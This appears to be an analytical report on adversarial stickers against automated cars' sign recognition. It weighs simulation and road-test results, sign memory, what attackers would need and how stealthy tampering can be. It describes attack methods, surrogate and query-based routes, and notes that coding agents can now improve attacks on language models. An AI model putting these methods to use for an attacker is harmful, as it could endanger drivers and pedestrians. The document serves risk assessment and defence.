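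In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) computed a pattern that looks like a red flower to people and put it on pedestrians' shirts in a driving simulator. One pedestrian wearing the pattern never made the car stop in ten runs. Two pedestrians who each wore half of it also failed to stop it when they stood still. When they walked along with the car so that the halves lined up for its camera, the car stopped in up to 50% of runs.

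When the researchers mounted the same pattern on a signpost at the full size of a stop sign, the car stopped much as it did for the normal sign. The disguise therefore made the pattern no more effective than a normal stop sign, and on clothing it was much less effective. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues chose the flower because its colour and shape resemble a stop sign, after other pictures, including a mountain scene, gave poor results. Some of the effect may come from that resemblance rather than from the computation.

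The table compares four goals by the cheapest means that the evidence supports.

| Attacker's goal | Cheapest known means | Does computation help? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm anyone at an intersection | Removing, felling or covering the sign | No, because human drivers can still read a sign with a sticker on it |
| Harm only automated cars | Plain tape for speed limits on one older camera; unclear for stop signs | Possibly, because people must still be able to read the sign |
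| Embarrass a manufacturer | Filming a car as it misreads a plainly altered sign | Very little, because a simple trick is more embarrassing |
| Make cars brake | Displaying an ordinary stop sign or a picture of one | Only to disguise the sign from people |

McAfee's test shows how little an attacker needs to embarrass a manufacturer. The business press covered it because the tool was a strip of tape, and a pattern that took months to compute would probably have been less embarrassing. Such a demonstration also need not endanger the public, since the people filming it can use their own car on a closed road and take the altered sign away afterwards.

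Only an attacker who wants to harm automated cars and spare other drivers has a clear reason to use an adversarial sticker instead of removing, covering or painting the sign. The sticker determines which cars miss the sign, but the attacker still cannot control who gets hurt, because a car that runs a stop sign may hit a vehicle with a human driver, a cyclist or a pedestrian.

In 2020 McAfee's head of threat research, Steve Povolny, told Beene it was "quite improbable" that anyone would use such an attack before truly autonomous cars arrived, and he hoped manufacturers would have fixed the flaws by then. He was talking about speed limits and driver assistance, where a person can still brake. For stop signs, an attacker has reason to compute an alteration only if the sign must stay readable, no plain alteration works, and a computed one does.

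## Do the stickers make production cars miss a stop sign?

Researchers have tried computed stickers on at least two production cars that can read stop signs. In a road test that Wang and colleagues presented in 2025 at NDSS, a computer security conference, one car recognized the sign every time, while the other reliably missed it with two of the six designs. Members of the same group at the University of California, Irvine, had simulated a car's approach to a stop sign in 2023, and their simulations help explain how an attack can fool a detector in most frames without changing how the car drives.

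### Why the simulated car kept stopping

For the simulations, Wang and colleagues tested three earlier hiding attacks on four detectors: three versions of YOLO, and Faster R-CNN. The attacks came from Eykholt and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* by Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022). None of these teams could provide source code, so Wang's group rebuilt two of the attacks and, for the third, printed images that Zhao's team had shared.

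The group stood the full-size printed signs beside a road and filmed them with a phone at distances from 45 metres down to 4. They divided this range into nine stretches and measured how often each detector found the sign in each stretch, using at least 400 frames for each measurement.

A simulated car then approached a stop sign ten times each at 25, 30 and 35 mph. At each distance, the simulator randomly deleted detections at the rate at which the real detector had missed the sign. The car also used a standard tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving system and a speed controller from OpenPilot, a driver-assistance program. The attacks had fooled the detectors in 5.2% to 71.2% of frames, but none made the car cross the stop line.

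The detectors missed the sign mostly at distances where a miss didn't affect whether the car stopped. At 30 mph, for example, the braking point was about 15 metres from the sign, and between 15 and 20 metres YOLO v3 still found the sign in 90.4% of frames under Zhao's attack. A tracker drops an object only after several misses in a row, which almost never happens at that detection rate, so the car was already tracking the sign when it reached the braking point.

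The 71.2% figure is also less impressive than it looks, because the detectors would have missed some frames without any sticker. The study lists how often each detector found a clean sign at each distance, and averaging those rates in the same way as the attack figures shows how many frames that is.

| Detector | Frames missed, clean sign | Frames missed, attacked sign | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
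| YOLO v2 | 66.4% | 71.2% | 4.8 points |
| YOLO v3, Zhao's attack | 44.5% | 53.1% | 8.6 points |
| YOLO v3, Jia's attack | 44.5% | 53.3% | 8.8 points |
| YOLO v5 | 26.0% | 41.0% | 15.0 points |
| Faster R-CNN | 0% | 5.2% | 5.2 points |

YOLO v2 never found a clean stop sign from more than 20 metres away, so nearly every frame beyond that distance counted as a success for the attack. Between 10 and 20 metres, it found the attacked sign slightly more often than the clean one. The attack made it miss the sign in more frames only within the last 10 metres, where a car travelling at 25 mph can barely stop in time anyway.

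The finding of no violations also has limits. Wang and colleagues' detailed results leave out speeds at which the simulated car ran a clean sign, which left only 25 mph for YOLO v2, and 25 and 30 mph for YOLO v3. The simulator also deleted each detection independently. If a real detector's misses come in clusters, a tracker will lose the sign more easily than it did in these runs.

The car did commit violations when the group varied the tracker and the braking for Jia's attack on YOLO v5 at 35 mph, crossing the line in about 18% of runs on average. All of these violations occurred with gentle braking, at 3.4 metres per second squared. At that rate, a car needs about 36 metres to stop from 35 mph, compared with about 20 metres at the harder rate of 6. At 35 to 40 metres, YOLO v5 detected even a clean sign in only about a quarter of frames. The published results for these settings include no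 runs with a clean sign, so it is unclear how many of the violations the sticker caused.

### An attack designed around the braking point

Earlier researchers had computed their patterns for a wide range of distances and treated every distance as equally important. Wang's group instead matched the sign sizes in the computation to those a camera records during a real approach, when the sign looks small most of the time. They also concentrated on the stretch between the point where the detector first finds the sign and the last point where the car can still brake in time.

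Each change alone raised the violation rate by an average of 20 to 28 percentage points, and together they raised it from zero to about 70%. The table gives the results for the combined redesign, with dashes for speeds the group left out.

| Detector | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 100% | – | – |
| YOLO v3 | 40% | 100% | – |
| YOLO v5 | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The redesign worked worst at low speed, and even the 10% for YOLO v5 required adjusting the pattern further. A slower car can brake later, so the sticker has to keep working at close range, where attacks are usually weaker. The low-speed result matters because 25 mph is a common limit on roads with stop signs.

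Per-frame rates can also be poor predictors of violations. The redesigned attack fooled YOLO v5 in 62.3% of frames and made the car cross the line in every run at 35 mph. The original attack fooled YOLO v2 in a higher share of frames, 71.2%, but caused no violations at 25 mph. Although the detectors and speeds differed, ranking the attacks by per-frame rate alone would have put them in the wrong order.

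Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues found a similar gap with appearing attacks in their simulator. Several of their patterns often made the detector report a stop sign, yet the car did not stop. The researchers left explaining why to future work.

In these simulations, a car can commit a violation even if it detects the sign. Under the redesigned attack, YOLO v5 missed the sign in more than 90% of frames until the car was 20 metres away. It missed the sign in 47.2% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, and in none between 5 and 10 metres. In many runs, the car probably braked too late rather than driving through at full speed. A car travelling at 35 mph that began braking hard 15 metres before the line would cross it at about 18 mph.

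Wang and colleagues also gave their redesigned attack two advantages that a real attacker would probably lack. They assumed full access to the detection model's internals (white-box access), and their simulated car did not remember signs it had already detected. They acknowledged that the effect on real cars remained unclear and called testing commercial systems an important next step.

### Four production cars on the road

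The later road test covered four production car models from some of the best-selling brands in the United States. Wang and colleagues reused the three attacks from the simulations because only the inventors of these attacks had shown a hiding attack working in the physical world against an unknown detection model. They computed each attack on two surrogate detection models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and tried it on a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign.

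The group drove each car past each altered sign three times at 5 mph on sunny afternoons. They counted an attack as successful if the car did not display the sign correctly. Not every car could read both kinds of sign, which left 30 combinations of attack, surrogate model, sign and car.

| Sign | Cars that read it | Combinations | Successful combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 2 | 12 | 2 |
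| 25 mph speed limit | 3 | 18 | 0 |
| Both | 4 | 30 | 2 (6.67%) |

Two of the six designs made the same car miss the stop sign, and both worked in all three runs. The other car that could read stop signs did not miss the sign with any of the designs, so the 6.67% average does not describe any of the cars. An attacker who happened to choose a design that worked on the vulnerable model could expect nearly every car of that model to miss the sign, at least under the test conditions, but the same sticker might not affect other models.

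In its press release, UC Irvine (2025) described the findings in more alarming terms, saying that stickers "can confuse self-driving vehicles" and quoting a co-author on the number of Waymo rides per week. But the group tested consumer cars with driver assistance, not Waymos.

The two successes still show that a transfer attack can hide a stop sign from a production car. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, the paper on the road test, describes some commercial sign readers as potentially much more vulnerable to transfer attacks than research models, but the evidence for this comes from one function of one car.

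### What the road test could have missed

An attack that works half the time would still fail in all three runs one time in eight. Some of the 28 unsuccessful combinations may therefore work occasionally, though it is unlikely that many work half the time.

The low speed in the test probably made the sign harder to hide. A car approaching at 5 mph has six times as long to find the sign as one covering the same distance at 30 mph. A pattern that failed in the test could therefore still hide the sign on an ordinary road, unless the higher speed also makes the pattern less effective.

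The two Wang studies also define system-level attack success differently. In the road test, an attack failed if the car displayed the sign at any time before passing it. A late detection hardly matters at 5 mph, but at 35 mph it could leave too little room to stop. The road test might therefore miss attacks that only delay detection. In the simulations, stopping too late counted as a violation, so the results don't separate cars that brake hard and cross the line slowly from cars that never brake.

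It is also unclear whether the group rebuilt Jia's attack at full strength. When Jia and colleagues tested their hiding attack from a car moving at 20 to 30 km/h, within 30 metres of the sign, it fooled YOLO v5 in 96.48% of 824 frames. In the 2023 simulation study, the rebuilt attack fooled YOLO v5 in an average of only about 12% of frames across the stretches between 4 and 30 metres. The two teams used different signs and differently trained detectors, which may explain much of the gap. The group came closer to the original result with the attack by Eykholt and colleagues, measuring 61.0% against 63.5% in the original study.

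Jia's attack had already worked on one production car. In 2022, Jia and colleagues put a pattern computed to hide the sign on a speed limit 40 sign, because the new car they used could read only speed limits. The car passed the sign without showing the limit on its screen. The team reported this with a photograph of the display but gave no success rate. When Wang and colleagues tried the method on four other cars, it failed with every car and both kinds of sign, so success against one commercial sign reader is evidently a poor guide to success against another.

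In a 2019 test by Morgulis and colleagues, about 40% of the selected signs fooled a production car, but the test does not add evidence that a sign can be hidden from a car. The team counted an attack as a failure if the car ignored the sign, since they considered this a valid way to deal with a suspicious one. The 40% includes signs that the car misread and signs that made its sign reader freeze for about a minute. The reader would presumably miss any other signs during that minute, but the team could not determine why it froze.

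The public does not know which car missed the stop sign. Wang and colleagues named five models, one of them a decoy, and informed the companies. Keeping the vulnerable model secret protected its owners, but it prevents other researchers from repeating the test. No one appears to have checked whether a plain sticker of the same size would also make the car miss the sign.

### How sign memory helps a car

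Production cars resisted attacks that had transferred well between research models. The group examined sign memory, which three of the four cars had, as a possible reason. In one test, a car that was shown a stop sign for only one second still displayed it a minute after the group hid the sign.

An ordinary tracker keeps a sign only briefly after the camera stops detecting it. The longest setting in the 2023 simulations dropped a sign after 40 missed frames, or two seconds at 20 frames per second. Sign memory depends on the car's position rather than the time since the last detection, which helps in ordinary traffic when a parked truck blocks the camera's view of a sign that was visible a moment earlier.

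Because the car stores the signs it detects, hiding a real sign from it is harder, but fake signs work better because the car stores them too. Ningfei Wang, the lead author of both studies, told UC Irvine that this made faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected".

An example from Wang and colleagues shows why an average over frames is misleading here. If an attack always fails in the first half of the approach and always works in the second, its average success rate is 50%. But a hiding attack with this pattern would always fail, because the car stores the sign in the first half, while an appearing attack would always succeed, because the car stores the false sign in the second.

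### Two formulas for system-level success

The same reasoning leads to a formula for each kind of attack. Suppose a car travels a distance *d* towards the sign at speed *v*, and has to detect a sign for a time *t* before storing it. During that time it covers a distance of *v* × *t*. The approach therefore contains

*m* = *d* / (*v* × *t*)

segments, each of which gives the car one opportunity to store the sign.

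Let *h*₁ be the probability that a hiding attack prevents storage in the first segment, *h*₂ the probability for the second, and so on. A hiding attack has to succeed in every segment. If the outcomes are independent, the probabilities multiply:

hiding success = *h*₁ × *h*₂ × … × *h*ₘ

An appearing attack has to succeed only once. Let *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on be the probabilities that the car stores the false sign in each segment. The attack fails completely only if it fails in every segment, so the chance of at least one success is

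appearing success = 1 − (1 − *a*₁) × (1 − *a*₂) × … × (1 − *a*ₘ)

If every segment has the same probability *x*, these formulas become *x*ᵐ for hiding and 1 − (1 − *x*)ᵐ for appearing. A published per-frame success rate can serve as *x*, although a segment may contain several frames.

If an attack has *x* = 0.5 and the approach has five segments, hiding succeeds with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%, and appearing succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. A per-frame measure would give both attacks 50%.

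| Success per segment | Segments | Hiding success | Appearing success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 5 | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 90% | 5 | 59.0% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 5 | 95.1% | over 99.9% |

The gap of 93.8 percentage points in the second row, which Wang and colleagues emphasize, is the largest that any value of *x* can produce with five segments. When *x* is 99%, the two attacks differ by only about 5 points, and with a single segment they do not differ at all. The difference of about 50 points between per-frame and system-level rates is also close to the maximum possible at *x* = 0.5. Sign memory reduces the success of a strong attack much less than that of an average one.

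A faster car has fewer segments in which to read the sign. Suppose a car needs half a second to store a sign and can read it over the last 27 metres. It then has about four segments at 30 mph and about 24 at 5 mph. An attack that works in 90% of segments would hide the sign in 66% of approaches at 30 mph, but in only 8% at 5 mph. These figures are illustrative, but an attack that failed in the slow road test could still succeed at normal speed, particularly against a car with sign memory.

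The formulas' weakest assumption is that the segments are independent. The same sticker, camera and sunlight are present throughout an approach, so an attack that works in one segment is probably more likely to work in the next. In the extreme case where an attack works in either every segment or none, hiding and appearing attacks with *x* = 0.5 would both succeed in 50% of approaches, however many segments there were. In the five-segment example, a hiding attack's real chance of success is probably between 3% and 50%.

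### What happens to the older results

Wang and colleagues used the formulas to rescore earlier attacks, averaging over three speeds and over storage times from 0.05 to 1 second. In one white-box comparison, the success rate for hiding the sign fell from 56.8% to 6.6%. For transfer attacks on other research models, the rescored rate was about 13%. These are estimates for a hypothetical car that combines a research detector with sign memory. They assume that successes are independent, and the true rates would be higher if successes cluster.

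Rescoring can also change which attack looks stronger. In some earlier work, a team's hiding attack had a higher per-frame success rate than its appearing attack, but the order reversed under system-level scoring. Some improvements also nearly disappeared, including a design change that seemed to add more than 20 percentage points to an attack's per-frame success but added only about 1 point at the system level.

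The redesigned attack's 70% violation rate is consistent with the low rescored figures, because Wang and colleagues designed that attack to work before the braking point and their simulated car had no sign memory. Sign memory would help such a car only if it detected the sign early enough to store it and still stop. No published road test appears to have used the redesigned attack on a production car, so its effect on one is unknown.

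### Does sign memory explain why the attacks failed?

Sign memory cannot be the whole explanation. In the stop-sign tests, the car without it recognized the sign with all six designs, while the car with it missed the sign with two. If sign memory were the main protection, we would expect the opposite. The group described sign memory only as a possible major factor.

The two cars differ in other ways and may use different cameras, detectors and training data, any of which could matter more than sign memory. A clean test would compare the same car with sign memory on and off, which probably only a manufacturer could arrange. The two cars that could read only speed limits both had sign memory and resisted every attack, but this fits several explanations equally well.

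The results suggest that transfer mattered more, because two combinations worked in all three runs and the other 28 never worked. If each approach had depended on independent chances, some attacks would probably have succeeded in only one or two runs. In the earlier example with 24 segments, even an attack with a 99% chance in each segment would succeed in all three runs only about half the time.

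The successful patterns therefore probably worked almost continuously on that car's detector, so the car had no sign detection to store in memory. Most of the other patterns may never have transferred to the cars' detectors. This is an inference from a small test, since only the manufacturers can see the detectors' output for each frame. If it is correct, sign memory offers little protection once an attacker has found a pattern that fully transfers.

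### Tests since the road test

No study published in 2026 appears to have tested whether an attack can make a production car miss a sign. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested production cars only with appearing attacks, which make a car detect a sign that isn't there.

Research models remain vulnerable in newer tests. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues to a real 35 mph speed limit sign. The researchers photographed the altered sign from four distances and tested four standard classifiers on the pictures. The classifiers read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases. After a new form of training, the same kinds of classifier were right in 12 of 16. The greatest distance was 4.58 metres, well short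 of the braking distance at normal speeds, and the test did not include finding the sign.

*The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026) replaced stickers with near-infrared light, which cameras can record but people cannot see, and reported high success rates against 12 machine-learning models at distances of up to 20 metres. An attacker would have to install a device instead of a print, so this result is weak evidence of what a sticker can do.

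The road test is more than two years old, so manufacturers have had time to respond to it. The maker of the vulnerable car may have fixed the weakness, but no public retest has confirmed this. Some manufacturers have also begun to replace separate sign readers with single driving networks. The results from the four tested cars don't reliably predict how those networks would perform.

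## What must an attacker know, and what effort does it take?

An attacker needs a model to compute the sticker on and, ideally, a way to test the sticker before putting it on a road sign. The table compares four levels of access.

| What the attacker has | What the attacker can compute | What the attacker can check | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car's own model | A pattern aimed at that model | Every candidate, on a computer | Manufacturers keep their models secret |
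| A similar public model | A pattern aimed at the public model | Whether it fools other public models | It may not fool the car |
| A car to test | Very little, because the car shows only its final reading | Whether a printed sign fools that type of car | Each test takes minutes and needs a printed sign |
| None of these | Nothing | Nothing | Success depends on luck |

### The car's own model

With full access, an attacker can calculate how each small change to a pattern affects the model's output, and can try thousands of candidates without printing any. Feng, Mangaokar and colleagues (2020) did this in *GRAPHITE* with a research classifier for German road signs. Their program chose which parts of the sign to cover and what to print there. They tried to make the classifier mistake each of ten types of sign for each of the other nine. For 84 of the 90 pairs, the pattern worked under more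 than 80% of simulated changes in viewpoint and lighting. Each pattern took about 40,000 runs of the model on average, which a computer can do unattended.

Carmakers don't publish their models, and Wang and colleagues know of no general method for reconstructing a commercial sign reader. But a determined group can break into a particular system. CCC's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), the programme entry for a talk at a German hacker conference, describes how researchers gained full control of a Tesla Autopilot computer by disturbing its power supply, after which they could extract code and user data. According to the electronics company Keysight (2024), the researchers took several months just to tune the circuitry.

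The talk was about recovering data, for example for crash investigations, and had nothing to do with stickers. An attacker with the same control could probably also copy the neural networks, but would then have to get them running outside the car. The manufacturer could replace the networks in the next software update.

### A similar public model

Most attackers would have to use a surrogate detector, which is easy to get. Wang and colleagues downloaded ready-made ones for their work on stop signs, but the attack programs were harder to obtain. For the road test, they had to rebuild all three attacks from the papers and consult the inventors, who would be less likely to help a vandal.

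The rebuilt attack by Jia and colleagues fooled its surrogate in 98.7% of cases, against 98.8% in the original paper. The other two rebuilt attacks succeeded in 60.5% and 84.5% of cases, against 63.5% and 60.5% in the originals. A skilled group can therefore recover an unpublished method. The close match for the attack by Jia and colleagues also means that a faulty copy probably doesn't explain why it failed on all four production cars.

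Predicting whether a pattern will transfer is much harder. An attacker can try it on other public models, but the results may be misleading. In the original papers, Jia's attack had a transfer rate of 89.8%, Zhao's 46.1% and Eykholt's 18.9%. Yet the two designs that fooled a production car came from Zhao's and Eykholt's methods. Eykholt's method worked with a pattern computed on Faster R-CNN but not with one computed on YOLO v5, and the reverse was true of Zhao's. Without a car to test on, an attacker would have had no good reason to pick either of the two designs that worked.

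The sign classifiers that researchers use most often may also make attacks look easier than they are. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024) found that two standard models, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, were significantly easier to fool than general-purpose networks.

*DARTS* (2018) shows that how dangerous an attack seems depends on which results are reported. When the researchers computed patterns on one sign classifier and tried them on another, between 3% and 7% succeeded on average. In drive-by tests, they reported only the best sign of each kind and concluded that success rates above 90% were possible with a well-chosen sign. An attacker who can't test on the target doesn't know which sign is best.

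Appearing attacks, which make a system detect a sign that isn't there, may transfer more easily. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* reports success rates of up to 97% on two production cars.

### A car to test

An attacker who owns or rents the right type of car can show it altered signs and watch how it responds. In principle, this is enough to compute a pattern without knowing anything about the model. The attacker makes a small change to the pattern, checks whether the result has improved, and repeats. The number of attempts this takes depends on how much of the system's output the attacker can see.

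Some systems output a confidence score for each detection, and an attacker can follow small drops in that score. In *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026) attacked three research detectors this way. The attack suppressed the main object in 90% of pictures for Faster R-CNN (median 177 queries), 59% for YOLOS (median 290) and 78% for YOLOv5 (median 1,079). Each pattern had to work in only one digital picture, though the team also ran a small test with printed patterns.

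A production car doesn't display such scores. When Morgulis and colleagues recorded a sign reader's output from a car's internal data network, they saw only the final reading. Feng and colleagues also tested an attack that uses only final readings. It needed an average of 126,000 queries to find a pattern that still worked under simulated changes in viewpoint and lighting, and an average of 566 when the pattern didn't have to survive those changes.

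The road test by Wang and colleagues gives an idea of how long it would take to query a real car. They needed more than two hours to drive each car past 14 signs three times, or about three minutes per pass. At that rate, 566 queries would take 28 hours, and 126,000 would take more than two years of eight-hour days. The attacker would also need a new sign for each query. The comparison is rough, because a real drive-by covers many viewpoints and so might replace several simulated queries.

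An attacker can also train a substitute model to imitate the target's outputs and then compute the attack on the substitute. Pavlitska and colleagues describe several experiments of this kind on sign classifiers. One team checked its attacks under 1,000 simulated transformations but never tested them in the real world. This method also needs many outputs from the target, and a car produces only one each time it passes the sign.

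A test car is much more useful for sorting finished designs. Morgulis and colleagues, who worked for the automotive supplier Harman, expected fewer than 5% of their patterns to fool the car, so they computed about 1,500 altered speed-limit signs. At one to four minutes each, this would take 25 to 100 hours on one machine. They showed the signs on a television screen, photographed them from various positions and ran the photographs through a second classifier. About 100 signs passed, and the team picked by hand which of them to print. They would have preferred to filter the signs with the car's own sign reader, but it worked only while the car was moving. The eventual success rate was about 40%, many times what they had first expected.

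An attacker with a test car can find out in an afternoon which of a handful of designs work on it. With Wang and colleagues' six stop-sign designs and the vulnerable car in their study, the attacker would have found the two that worked, but with the other car that could read stop signs, they would have found none. Many research groups have used cars that were easy to get. Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented theirs, McAfee used employees' cars, and *MobilBye* (2019) tested a driver-assistance camera that is sold separately from the car. Combining a public model with a test car is therefore the most realistic route for a capable attacker, although a successful test shows only that the design works on that type of car.

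### No access at all

Some attacks presented as needing no knowledge of the target still require a model on which to compute the pattern. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* assumes an attacker who can alter the sign but has no access to the car's sign reader, and *DARTS* describes its transfer attacks as requiring no knowledge of the system. In both cases the researchers computed the patterns on their own models, so these are surrogate attacks.

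Someone without a model could only copy a published pattern or guess. The published pattern would have been computed for a different model and perhaps a different sign, and the person would not know whether it had worked. Guessing is also unlikely to work, since random placement failed in McAfee's laboratory.

Even attacks that need no details of the model require some technical knowledge. For the infrared attack by Kühr and colleagues, the attacker must know whether the car's camera filters out infrared light. They also need basic electrical engineering skills to build the attack's display from cheap parts, because nobody sells one ready-made.

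### Two specialists try to reproduce an attack

Most evidence on attackers' effort comes from people who invented an attack and wanted to show that it worked. In *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Hamon and Junklewitz instead tried to use someone else's attack. They work at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and have expertise in AI and cybersecurity.

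They chose the white-box version of GRAPHITE because they considered it the most advanced method with adequate documentation and public code. They used the same classifier and ten sign types as Feng and colleagues. They also had full access to the model, which put them in a much better position than someone attacking a production car.

Hamon and Junklewitz still had trouble with the code. The paper left out several settings, some of which they found only in the published program, and they had to fix faults in that program. They eventually wrote their own version. The measure of success was robustness, the share of simulated changes in viewpoint and lighting under which the classifier gives the wrong answer the attacker wanted.

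| Test | Average robustness |
|---|---|
| Original program, as published | 77.53% |
| Their version, same simulated changes | 75.37% |
| Their version, different simulated changes | 54.97% |

The close match between the first two figures shows that the attack had been rebuilt correctly. The drop to 54.97% suggests that the patterns were partly tailored to the changes Feng and colleagues had simulated, and a real road would bring changes that nobody had simulated.

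Hamon and Junklewitz then added disturbances that might affect a real sticker, including a slight rotation, a shift in the printed colours, and changes in brightness and perspective. Robustness fell from 0.70 to 0.23 with a change of perspective alone, and to 0.07 with the worst combination. Results varied widely between pairs of signs, so some patterns held up much better than these averages.

Finally, they printed patterns on ordinary office paper and placed them as accurately as they could on a real European stop sign in a laboratory. Changes in distance or angle strongly affected the attack, and a small adjustment of the camera was enough to make it fail. Changes in lighting had relatively little effect. They ran this test to explore the difficulties and gave no success rate.

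Feng and colleagues had reported much better physical results. Using the version of GRAPHITE that needs only final readings, they made a classifier misread a sign as a 30 km/h limit in 201 of 210 photographs taken from different viewpoints and in different light. The two tests used different versions of the attack and different prints, so they don't directly contradict each other. Still, the gap suggests that success depends on know-how that the inventors had and two capable outsiders lacked.

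Hamon and Junklewitz concluded that such attacks were not easy to carry out on real roads "without a significant investment of resources and knowledge". Their conclusion is based on one attack, tried by two people with limited time. A patient team might well have succeeded, and a less qualified person would probably have given up earlier.

### Who would go to this trouble?

In the study's threat scenario, attackers either alter road signs, for example with stickers, or break into cars or the servers that send out software updates, and feed manipulated images to a whole fleet. The scenario, which could lead to deaths, assumes in both forms that the attackers are skilled, invest considerable resources, and know how to attack ordinary software as well as machine learning.

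An attacker who hacked the servers and controlled the software in a fleet of cars could do far more damage, but would not need to fool the cars' cameras. That danger should therefore not count as risk from adversarial signs.

Hamon and Junklewitz found the likelihood of their scenario hard to estimate. They wrote that accounts of attackers' motives, costs and benefits were "not empirically backed-up", and they left motives out of their experiments. They also noted that an attacker might get a similar effect by altering a sign at random, which would make the computed attack even less likely.

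Two other papers from 2023 give the same impression. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* reviewed attacks that others had described as real-world cases. In some, academics had attacked real or realistic systems without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* describes an earlier study in which academic and industry researchers could not identify any real attacker who had computed attacks from a model's gradients, the standard white-box method. This is weak evidence about future attacks, and a failed sticker on a stop sign would probably leave no record. But the finding fits what NIST reported about phishing.

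### How the effort compares with ordinary vandalism

| | Removing, covering or painting a sign | Using a computed sticker |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Using simple tools | Programming, machine learning and accurate printing |
| Preparation | Almost none | Long; McAfee's project took 18 months |
| Equipment | A wrench, a bag or a spray can | A computer, a printer and preferably a car to test |
| Exposure at the roadside | One short visit | One short visit, with more care over placement |
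| Checking the result | Looking at the sign | Driving the right type of car past it |

An imitator would need less time than the 18 months McAfee spent, because much of that went into finding out what was possible. Hamon and Junklewitz don't say how long they worked, but they used two professional graphics cards and describe putting considerable effort into programming.

Nobody appears to have timed either kind of tampering at a real junction, so the entries on exposure are estimates. Both kinds of attacker have to walk up to a sign in public. Preparing a sticker takes extra time, but the attacker does that elsewhere, so it adds little risk of being caught. Placement could matter, though. Hamon and Junklewitz included a rotation of just five degrees among their disturbances because people don't apply stickers perfectly.

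Sticker attacks and ordinary vandalism require different levels of skill, but the difference in how easily the attacker can check the result may matter more. A vandal can see that a sign is down, while an attacker who uses a sticker can see only that the sticker is still in place. A passing car that fails to stop is weak evidence that the sticker works, since human drivers run stop signs too. To find out, the attacker has to ride in a car of the right type, and even then the result may not hold for other cars or after a software update.

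Ordinary vandalism takes roughly the same small effort at every sign, whereas most of the work on an adversarial sticker goes into its design. Having to do a lot of design work would therefore deter someone who wants to tamper with one junction more than someone who plans to use the same design many times.

### What coding agents change

Much of the effort in the 2023 study went into software, which has become much easier to produce with coding agents, AI systems that write programs, run them and correct the errors. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, found that in March 2025 the best agents completed about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The length of task that agents can handle has grown rapidly since then.

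An experiment from that earlier period involved work similar to Hamon and Junklewitz's. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents papers on defences for image classifiers, along with the code, and asked them to write attacks that broke the defences. The researchers first had to get the published code running. Most of it still failed after a few hours of work, typically because it relied on outdated software or lacked instructions. One agent broke 75% of the defences that had been rewritten as teaching exercises but only 13% of those in real research code. The best result on the real code was 21%.

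Agents have since begun to improve on published attack methods. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave them a library of existing attacks on language models, the earlier results and a program that scored each new attempt. The agents devised white-box attacks that outperformed all of the 30-plus existing methods in the comparison. Attacking a language model differs from fooling a camera, but both involve searching for an input that makes a neural network fail.

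No published study appears to have asked an agent to reproduce an attack on road signs, so the effect of agents on this kind of attacker can only be inferred. An agent could probably now do much of the work that slowed Hamon and Junklewitz down, such as finding missing settings, repairing old code and rebuilding a method from its description. It could also let someone with little training in machine learning attempt the computation. The 2023 study is therefore no longer a good guide to how much programming skill an attacker needs.

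Even with an agent's help, printing changes the colours, someone has to place the sticker accurately, and the attacker doesn't know the car's model. The agents in *Claudini* could score every attempt automatically, but a production car gives an attacker no such score. An agent could help an attacker produce many more candidate patterns, but testing them would still require a car, printed signs and time on the road.

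## Can the tampering escape notice and single out its victims?

An adversarial sticker takes more work than removing a sign, so it has to offer the attacker some advantage. It might go unfixed for longer than a missing sign, or it might endanger only the road users the attacker wants to harm. Researchers usually call the first advantage stealth, but they use the word in several senses.

### Three kinds of stealth

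Tampering is stealthy in the strictest sense if nobody sees any change to the sign. It can also stay in place because people see the change but take it for graffiti or wear, or suspect something is wrong but don't report it.

Stealth matters on a road only if it keeps the sticker up. A sticker comes down when somebody notices it, thinks it worth reporting and gets a road agency to act. As an example, the table gives the average time until the first report if 2,000 people pass the sign each day. The traffic and reporting rates are invented, but the two shares of people who notice the sticker are close to the results of two experiments described below.

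| People who notice the sticker | If 1 in 1,000 of them reports it | If 1 in 100,000 of them reports it |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.7 days | 67 days |
| 5% | 10 days | 1,000 days |

A sticker that most people notice but hardly anyone reports can stay up longer than one that few people notice. The example leaves out routine inspections and assumes that every passer-by is a different person. In practice, many drivers pass the same sign every day, and someone who ignored the sticker on Monday will probably ignore it on Tuesday.

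No study appears to have measured how often people report altered signs, but people tolerate a lot of damage. At least 11 people noticed the fallen stop sign in Hillsborough County without reporting it, and the Utah survey found about 1,500 vandalized signs still standing beside state roads. An attacker's sticker may therefore not need to be invisible if it looks ordinary enough that nobody reports it.

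### Attempts to make the change invisible

Researchers have nonetheless tried recently to design patterns that people can't see. *The Outline of Deception*, from December 2025, confines the computed pattern to a band along the edge of the sign, since drivers look mainly at the numbers and symbols in the middle. The program that computed the pattern also penalized colours and textures that stood out from the rest of the sign.

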